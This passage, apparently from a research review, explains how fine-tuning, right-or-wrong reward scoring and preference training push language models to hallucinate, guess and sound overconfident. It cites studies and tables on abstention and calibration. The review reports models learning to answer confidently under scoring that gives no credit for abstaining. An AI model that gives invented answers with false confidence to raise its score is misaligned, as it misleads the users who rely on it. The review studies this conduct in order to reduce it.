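This suggested a way to train a more cautious reward model. Kang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, and an automatic fact-checker gave 2 points for each true statement and subtracted 3 for each false one. They trained a reward model on these scores, starting from the same base model. Llama wrote mostly false statements about subjects it lacked knowledge of, so the reward model was trained on mostly low scores for the subjects it couldn't judge. They compared this reward model with one trained on responses from GPT-3.5, whose knowledge differs from Llama's.

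| Training of the writing model | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own responses | 64% | 80% |

When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog called Sam and his owner Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. Across the test, the model trained with the cautious reward model produced at least as many true statements as the other model and far fewer false ones.

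### Answers written by a stronger model

Many developers have trained small models on answers from larger ones, and these answers reliably include facts the small models don't know. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results looked impressive at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's outputs authoritative in tone before this training and 98% to 99% after it, compared with 98% for ChatGPT.

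The models learned to sound like ChatGPT but did not gain its knowledge. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20 to 15 and LLaMA 7B's from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The drop in score is weaker evidence of invention than it looks, because Natural Questions counts only exact matches with a listed answer, and a chatty reply can fail that test even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data clashed with the benchmark's format. When they trained on about 6,000 short benchmark-style questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the scores rose to 27 and 22. Some of those answers must have been new to LLaMA, so learning from a better-informed model doesn't always lower accuracy. The study didn't measure how often the models would have declined to answer.

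Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, did let the model abstain. They asked LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B the same TriviaQA questions. For each model, they built a training set that kept its correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions. The results below are averages over five training lengths.

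| Source of the training answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Training on the larger model's answers more than doubled the small model's errors, which Wee and Baghdadi take as confirmation of the hypothesis. But the small model also attempted about 1,570 more questions, and it got half of the additional answers right. Since LLaMA 13B knew more, the training set built from its answers contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which alone could make a model less likely to decline. Separating this effect from that of training on unfamiliar answers would take a comparison like the one Kang and colleagues made with random labels, for example by removing "I don't know" examples from the 7B set until both sets had the same share.

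The additional right answers also mean that the model trained on its own answers was too cautious. This may be partly because Wee and Baghdadi judged what a model knew from a single attempt at each question. If LLaMA 7B could often produce a fact but missed it on that attempt, they would have put "I don't know" in its training set as the answer.

### A habit of answering or damage to stored facts

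Training a model on answers it does not know can teach it a habit of answering when it could have declined, which adds errors on questions it could never answer. The training can also damage the model's knowledge, so that it gets questions wrong that it used to get right. This can happen even in a model that has never declined anything. Kang and colleagues studied the habit. The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% that Gekhman and colleagues measured looks more like damage.

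Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on new facts can damage its existing knowledge. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, then continued its training on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Larger groups of new people made the loss worse. Mixing in old biographies reduced the eventual loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. Further training on a subset of the original people caused no such drop. A habit of answering can't explain the damage, because this model only ever completed biographies and so had no tendency to decline that the new training could have removed.

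Looking for the cause, Zucchet and colleagues found that the network's attention, which passes information from one word to another, stayed very stable. They then reproduced the loss in a toy network with no attention. This suggests that the cause lies in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts as pairs of a subject and an answer.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B four facts about each of a set of invented people, such as their university and the subject they studied. They then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about the same attributes. When every question about one attribute concerned people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. When some of those questions concerned familiar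 people, the damage stayed small until unfamiliar people dominated. In the damaged models, attention to the person's name had weakened. Adding a small amount of data about familiar people late in training restored that attention and much of the accuracy.

The two studies may differ because Zucchet and colleagues used only biographical sentences, while Dang and colleagues trained their model on a question format. Dang and colleagues' result also suggests that the habit of guessing and the damage to stored knowledge can overlap. A model that attends little to the name will give an answer typical of the question, which is the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe, even when it has stored that person's details. Those details would be inaccessible rather than erased, which would explain why training on a small amount of data the model already knows restores them.

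*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to tell the mechanisms apart. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and the range of answers were the same, and every fact was new to the model, so a general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer should have formed in both cases. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after training on a million invented names and by about 4 after training on a million codes.

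The effect was also gradual. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for places with name-like names, 7.2 when one piece of each name was replaced with a piece of random code, 3.8 when two pieces were replaced, and 2.1 for pure codes. Before any of this training, the model's internal representations of the four kinds of name already differed in how closely they resembled those of real cities, and the kinds with closer resemblance had larger losses.

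Interference between similar names gives a reason for a model to forget where Milan is, while a habit of guessing gives no obvious one. This holds even though a habit learned on strange codes might not carry over to Milan, which looks nothing like them. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't show how much it had started to guess about places it didn't know.

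### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the network's store of facts as one large table of associations, a matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and the score of an answer for a subject is $u_y^\top W k_x$. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new subject $x_j$ with the answer $a_j$. For an old subject $x_h$, the score of any answer $y$ changes by approximately

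$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan as well, because the two names have similar vectors. Each such step is small, but after enough of them, Greece can overtake Italy. Facts that the model holds by a narrow margin should go first. In line with this, questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly only under some prompts lost 18 to 19 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the firmly known ones.

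The theory correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. It implies that damage should grow with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The codes had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. A million codes therefore have at least twenty times the total squared overlap of 10,000 invented names, yet they did less than half the damage. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative. Much of the 0.45 may come from features that all the vectors share, which wouldn't make the model confuse one place with another.

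### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues also repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. The model's accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When the unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

Their remedy is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher, unlike the one described earlier, has no additional information. The researchers train the model for one pass on known facts so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy, $\theta_1$, as the teacher. They then continue training on all the facts with a second term in the loss:

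$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the training answers. The second penalises it when its token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With this penalty, the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without it, and its accuracy on the old facts ended at 91%.

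The penalty applies to the model's outputs rather than its weights, which seems to matter. Several methods that restrict changes to the weights left accuracy on old facts between 80% and 83%. In a test with invented places, applying the output penalty to just the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. The penalty needed to protect the likely alternatives to the answer, such as the names of other countries.

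If developers don't want the model to learn new facts, they can train only some of its weights. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it learned the question format but just 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. For the two larger models, they had to restrict training further, to one of the attention mechanism's weight matrices.

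These methods protect what the model already knows, but they don't train it to hold back when it doesn't know an answer. A model with frozen feed-forward layers is still trained to give specific answers to thousands of questions it can't answer, and by Kang and colleagues' argument, that should encourage blind guesses. A developer could prevent all the loss of existing knowledge and still have a model that makes up a birthday for Kalai.

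### From trivia to ordinary assistant data

Nearly all these experiments used short factual questions, but people also ask assistants to write emails, fix code and give advice. The damage also depends on the number of training passes. In the first study, it was worst after 50 passes, and stopping early avoided most of it.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. On 229 facts that the base model knew well, accuracy started at 82.1%, rose to 86.9% after three passes and fell to 79.5% after five. The paper reports a loss of 7.4 points from the peak, but the loss from the start is only 2.6 points, or about six questions. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. The damage therefore also appears with realistic data, but it is much smaller than in the trivia experiments.

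How many unfamiliar facts such data contains depends on the base model as much as on the data, since a larger model would know more of them. Those 229 facts came from a sample of 1,000 that a larger model had extracted from Alpaca, so Qwen2.5-1.5B firmly knew fewer than a quarter of the sample. The other 771 include facts it knew in part, so the unknown share is at most 77% and probably far lower. This is also a share of the facts, not of the examples, many of which contain no facts to learn. The overall share may not be the most important number, since Dang and colleagues found that a few examples can do serious harm if every fact of one type is new. A data set of mostly familiar material could still teach a model to guess birthdays if all the birthdays in it were new.

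Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, tested the effect of removing unfamiliar material from a real instruction set, WizardLM-Evol-Instruct-70k. For each instruction that called for factual knowledge, GPT-3.5 wrote a short text containing that knowledge and three multiple-choice questions about it. If a base model did badly on the questions, the researchers treated the example as unfamiliar to that model. They then fine-tuned the model either without the unfamiliar examples or with refusals in place of those examples' responses.

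GPT-4 judged how many of the resulting models' responses contained hallucinations. For Llama-2 7B, discarding the mismatched examples lowered the rate by one to four percentage points on three sets of general instructions, and from 64% to 54% on TruthfulQA. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell by one to two points on all four tests. Refusals had a larger effect in some cases. They lowered Pythia 7B's rate on TruthfulQA from 85% to 60%, though a model that refuses more questions has fewer chances to be wrong.

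Wan and colleagues also report that base models with more mismatched examples went on to hallucinate more. This comparison is hard to interpret, because a base model that knows less will have more mismatches and would make more mistakes anyway. Removing the mismatched examples from one model's training set is a better test. Most of the problem remained after they were removed, with Llama-2 7B still hallucinating in 21% to 47% of its responses to general instructions. Multiple-choice questions written by GPT-3.5 surely miss some unfamiliar facts, so the true contribution of mismatched examples may be larger than one to four points, but it would have to be many times larger to account for most of these errors.

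## How rewards change guessing

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers, so it can teach the model to guess even if no example answer contains a guess. Whether it does depends on how the scorer rates "I don't know" compared with a wrong answer.

### What a score does to an unsure model

Suppose a model responds to a question about a birthday with a date some of the time, with probability $g$, and otherwise says "I don't know". Let $s_{\mathrm{ans}}$ be the average score of its dates and $s_{\mathrm{idk}}$ the score for abstaining. Training changes the weights in whatever direction raises the expected score. If $z$ is the model's readiness to answer, measured as the log-odds of $g$, the push on it is

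$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = g(1-g)\,(s_{\mathrm{ans}} - s_{\mathrm{idk}})$$

where $J$ is the expected score. If a right date earns one point and everything else earns nothing, $s_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is simply the chance of being right. That chance is never quite zero, so the push is always towards answering.

A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so rewards on that question alone only weakly encourage guessing. But a model probably doesn't learn when to decline separately for each question. Training on thousands of questions that it gets right a third of the time could make it more likely to answer in general, and therefore to invent birthdays.

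The score also affects which date the model gives. Suppose the evidence makes date A 60% likely and date B 40% likely. A model trained to predict text does best by assigning them those probabilities. If each correct answer gets one point, a model that draws its answers in those proportions scores 0.52 points per question on average, while a model that always says A scores 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on A. This kind of scoring can explain why an assistant would give 95% of its probability to one unsupported date, which copying informed speakers couldn't explain.

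### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If an answer is right with probability $c$ and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score for answering is

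$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when $c$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is $4c - 3$. An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2, and a randomly guessed birthday loses 2.99. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.) A scorer can create the same incentive by giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

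The earlier example of a hundred questions shows how much the penalty matters. The model has stored 50 of the answers, and a tenth of its guesses on the rest are right.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its demonstrators | 54 | 36 | 10 | 54 | −54 |
| Always answers | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | −80 |
| Abstains whenever it lacks the answer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

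Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that always answers scores highest. Training on that score would remove even the ten abstentions that a perfect imitator learns from its demonstrators.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below an invented answer.

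A benchmark score isn't a training reward, however, and the company accepts in its summary of the 2025 paper that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but the survey shows only that the incentive exists and doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

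In an experiment in the 2026 version, models answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Its score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would therefore fall by ten points. The method also reduced both wrong and right answers for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

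The same researchers tested whether a model would behave differently if the prompt stated the scoring. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5%, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong. About 9% of the additional answers were right. The older o4-mini, which hardly ever declined, got 20.2% right under the same instructions. GPT-5-mini can thus guess as well as o4-mini, but by default it mostly doesn't. This shows that a developer can release a model that often declines to answer, with somewhat lower headline accuracy as a result.

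Stating a penalty works less well. The four larger models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors, all four still scored below zero in tests run in February 2026. Each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Rewards from human preference

An automatic check against the right date gives "10 September" and "possibly 10 September" the same score. Such a check can teach a model to guess, but it doesn't reward sounding certain. Scores based on human preference can reward both guessing and sounding certain, since raters see the wording and often can't check the fact.

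People seem to respond to how confident an answer sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which people were likely to act on a wrong answer that sounded confident and to double-check a right one that sounded hesitant. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the preference data that developers use to train reward models and found that annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. A rater comparing two answers about an obscure scientist's birthday, one hedged and one not, may have little besides the wording to judge them by.

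Reward models trained on such choices can learn the same bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached stated confidence scores to responses and had reward models rate them. The reward models tended to give higher ratings to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. A language model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by claiming to be sure, even if its answers don't improve. The experiment used explicit confidence scores, so it is only indirect evidence about the unhedged tone of ordinary replies.

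The training algorithm can then magnify a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. They also usually assume that the difference in reward between two responses determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If a share $P$ of raters prefers response A to response B, the fully trained model $\pi$ gives them probabilities in the ratio

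$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose A is a confident answer, B is the same answer with a hedge, the starting model writes them equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, just as the raters would choose. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time.

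Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish from the model's output. Their paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), points out that this can happen even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. If their argument is extended to hedging, raters would need only a slight dislike of hedging for a model to stop hedging almost entirely.

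Real models do lose variety during assistant training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, made responses to open-ended requests less diverse. The formula can't fully explain this loss, because it doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning.

Preference training can also reduce hallucination, though the best-known early results are mixed. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT comparison, the base model GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time on tasks with a supplied text. The model trained on human preferences did so 21% of the time, but the version with only supervised fine-tuning did so even less often.

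The improvement over GPT-3 may not carry over to answers from memory. A rater who has the source text can see that it doesn't contain an invented detail, so preference training can penalise the invention, but without a source an invented birthday looks the same as a real one. OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they produced the training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. This may be why the reinforced model invented more than the supervised one.

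### Rewards for correct final answers

Since about 2024, developers have relied heavily on automatic checks of final answers to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. These checks closely resemble the one-point scoring that Kalai and colleagues analyse, and some of the models trained this way guess more.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes tests of both models on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a software developer, drew attention to the results on his blog.

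| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, and o3 to 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 would then have attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The system card describes accuracy as a measure of attempted answers, which would make this reading wrong, but then each row should add up to 100%, and neither does.

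One-point scoring would reward that trade, since it gives a point for each of the 12 additional right answers and deducts nothing for the 17 additional errors. But o1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in many ways besides their rewards. OpenAI adds that smaller models like o4-mini know less about the world, which would raise their error rate under any scoring. Better evidence requires testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

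Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made that comparison with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with one point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else. To create test problems with no answer, they had o3-mini remove or blur essential information in existing ones. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the answer could be many different numbers. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

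Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates still fell for all four models after standard training, by more than 80% in some cases. Three of the models then declined at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in any of three test sets, and two of those three declined at most 1%. The fourth, a small maths model, declined 16% of the questions in one set and no questions in the other two.

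Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point.

| Model | Unanswerable maths problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

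Changing the reward reversed the behaviour of the three larger models, and what they learned from maths carried over to questions of fact. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on four of the five sets of ordinary maths problems, but by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, a set of 40 competition problems. Some of the loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's supposedly unanswerable problems by hand, and about 13% failed. A model that is rewarded for declining a solvable problem will learn to decline others.

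These results are about questions that nobody can answer. A typical factual question in the test was where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues' revised rule rewards declining only if the question is unanswerable. Kalai's birthday has an answer, so a model that declines to give it gets no reward, the same as if it had answered incorrectly. An unsure model should therefore decline when the chance that the question is unanswerable is greater than its chance of answering correctly. This may teach a model to spot missing information without teaching it to admit that it has forgotten a date.

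*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that call for abstention, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the fields it concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state it. If that is right, the training changed how the models use this information more than it removed it.

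Reasoning models don't always guess more, though. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't reason at length before replying. OpenAI suggested that extra reasoning may help a model recognise questions it can't answer. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, declined most of the SimpleQA questions by default. Since models that reason at length can still often decline to answer, the scoring is a more likely cause of the guessing than the reasoning.

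Research from 2026 mostly supports that reading. Hu, Zhang and colleagues conclude in their review that right-or-wrong rewards make models less well calibrated. The four models that scored below zero under a stated penalty were all among the best of their time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of capability scores but no measure of calibration in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers may measure calibration privately, but a model that guesses less gets little public credit for it.

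### Rewarded guesses and copied guesses

A model might guess because it imitates speakers who know the answer or because guesses score well, and these explanations predict different behavior. A perfect imitator would decline as often as the people it learned from, and spread its answers over everything they might have known. A model trained with one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else should almost never decline, and should settle on its most likely answer. The near-zero refusal rates after standard training fit the scoring explanation much better, especially since the prompt had invited the models to say "I don't know".

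DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which is consistent with both imitation and guessing to earn points. The variation looks more like imitation, because a model that had settled on one answer would have repeated it. But if the model had no information about the date, every guess was equally likely to earn the point, so the scoring gave it no reason to prefer one.

The remedy depends on why the model guesses. If it guesses because it copied people who knew more, developers can rewrite the example answers to match what the model knows. That won't last if reinforcement learning with one-point scores comes afterwards, because abstaining will then earn less than guessing. The scoring has to change too. In Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, a higher score for abstaining led the model to abstain instead of guessing.

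Preference rewards combine the two causes. When raters prefer confident answers, they reward the model for sounding knowledgeable, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the imitation that began in supervised fine-tuning. Penalising wrong dates would reduce the guessing, but the remaining wrong answers could sound as confident as before unless the raters or the reward model also stopped favouring confident wording.

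Changing the score may also not be enough if a model has almost stopped abstaining. The training update to its tendency to answer is proportional to $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the probability that it answers, so the update is about 1/250 as strong for a model that answers 99.9% of the time as for one that answers half the time. Reinforcement learning can't reward an "I don't know" that the model never writes. This may be why the small maths model hardly improved on unanswerable maths problems when the others did. Developers would first need to train such a model on example answers that make it abstain some of the time, and then use a score that rewards it for abstaining on the right questions.

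## Confidence before and after assistant training

One-point scoring and preference training should both push a model to settle on a single answer. A model that has been through assistant training (a tuned model) should therefore be more confident in its answers than its base model, even if it is not correct more often. Many developers release both versions, so researchers can compare them on the same questions.

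### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, as long as the right answer was among the options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration and accuracy both fell because the model chose that option too rarely. Including twenty sample questions in the prompt didn't help. So before any assistant training, the model was better at comparing the listed answers than at rejecting them all.

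The researchers also had the models judge their own answers. The model read the question and its proposed answer, then chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" is called P(True). Without sample judgements in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50%, but with twenty samples it was reasonably well calibrated.

In another test, they trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Given one trivia question the model usually got right and one it usually got wrong, this output scored the first higher 86% of the time. On a story-completion task it wasn't trained on, the figure was 61%, where chance would give 50%. This measure of ranking, called AUROC, is separate from calibration, since adding the same amount to every confidence score changes the calibration but not the ranking.

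Kadavath and colleagues' paper is mostly about base models, but it includes a quick experiment on one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That model looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature, a number $T$ that flattens or sharpens the probabilities $p_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2.5$, a model that gives two dates 95% and 5% gives them about 76% and 24%. This setting largely fixed calibration on three tests. It doesn't change how the model ranks the options for each question, so the training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing its information about which questions were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that no temperature can undo.

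OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison well known. Its calibration plots for part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, show that the base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, while the tuned model's does not. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. The same training also made GPT-4 much better at answering TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

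Asking a tuned model how sure it is can recover some of the lost calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with the probabilities of their answers. On three sets of questions, stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with half the calibration error. Like the temperature result, this suggests that tuned models keep some information about their uncertainty that their answer probabilities no longer show directly.

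### Separating the weights from the chat template

These studies did not show whether the changed weights or the chat format caused the loss of calibration. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, each as a base model, as a tuned model given plain text, and as a tuned model given the same question in a chat template. The table gives the calibration error of the answer probabilities, in percentage points.

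| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning added 13.1 points on average and the template another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, even as calibration worsened.

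The averages obscure a difference between model families. In the two Llama models, the template added about as much calibration error as tuning did. In the Qwen and Gemma models, tuning added nearly all of it, but there may have been little room left for the template to add more. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in the chat format, and its calibration error was 42 points, the same as if it had been completely certain of every answer.

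Adding the template is the closest this experiment comes to switching on the Assistant role without changing the weights. The small average effect suggests that the role contributes to overconfidence but isn't its main source. This effect may understate the role's influence, because a tuned model may write as the Assistant even without the template. Testing the base models in a chat format would help settle this, but the experiment didn't include that test.

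The template's effect was also less consistent when the researchers asked the models to rate each option separately. They used P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models by every method, with or without the template. Adding the template improved P(True) calibration in three of the six models and worsened it in the other three. With percentages, it clearly helped one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with the verbal scale, it helped only Gemma 3 27B.

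### Answers in the Assistant's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the Assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher average confidence was when the answer was in the Assistant's turn.

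| Measure of confidence | Six open models, multiple choice | Six open models, free-form answers | GPT-5.2, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 35. The models' ratings were also inconsistent. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the Assistant's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

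Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model implicitly trusts an answer because it would have given a different one if it had been less confident. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers supplied all four options in turn, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers it was rating. An answer's position in the transcript was enough to raise the model's confidence in it, as Ortega and colleagues' theory of self-delusion would predict for a model that treats the Assistant's words as evidence of what the Assistant knows.

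There are simpler explanations. In training dialogues, the Assistant's answers are probably right more often than the answers that users ask it to check, so a model could learn this pattern without any notion of ownership. The prompts for the percentages also differed in wording, as one used "your answer" and the other used "the answer". The test compared two positions in a chat, so it doesn't show whether a base model given a similar transcript would do the same.

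The researchers suggest putting the effect to practical use by showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking how confident it is that the answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, this cut calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure. However, it tended to lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The confidence scores become more realistic, but there is little sign that they become more useful for identifying errors.

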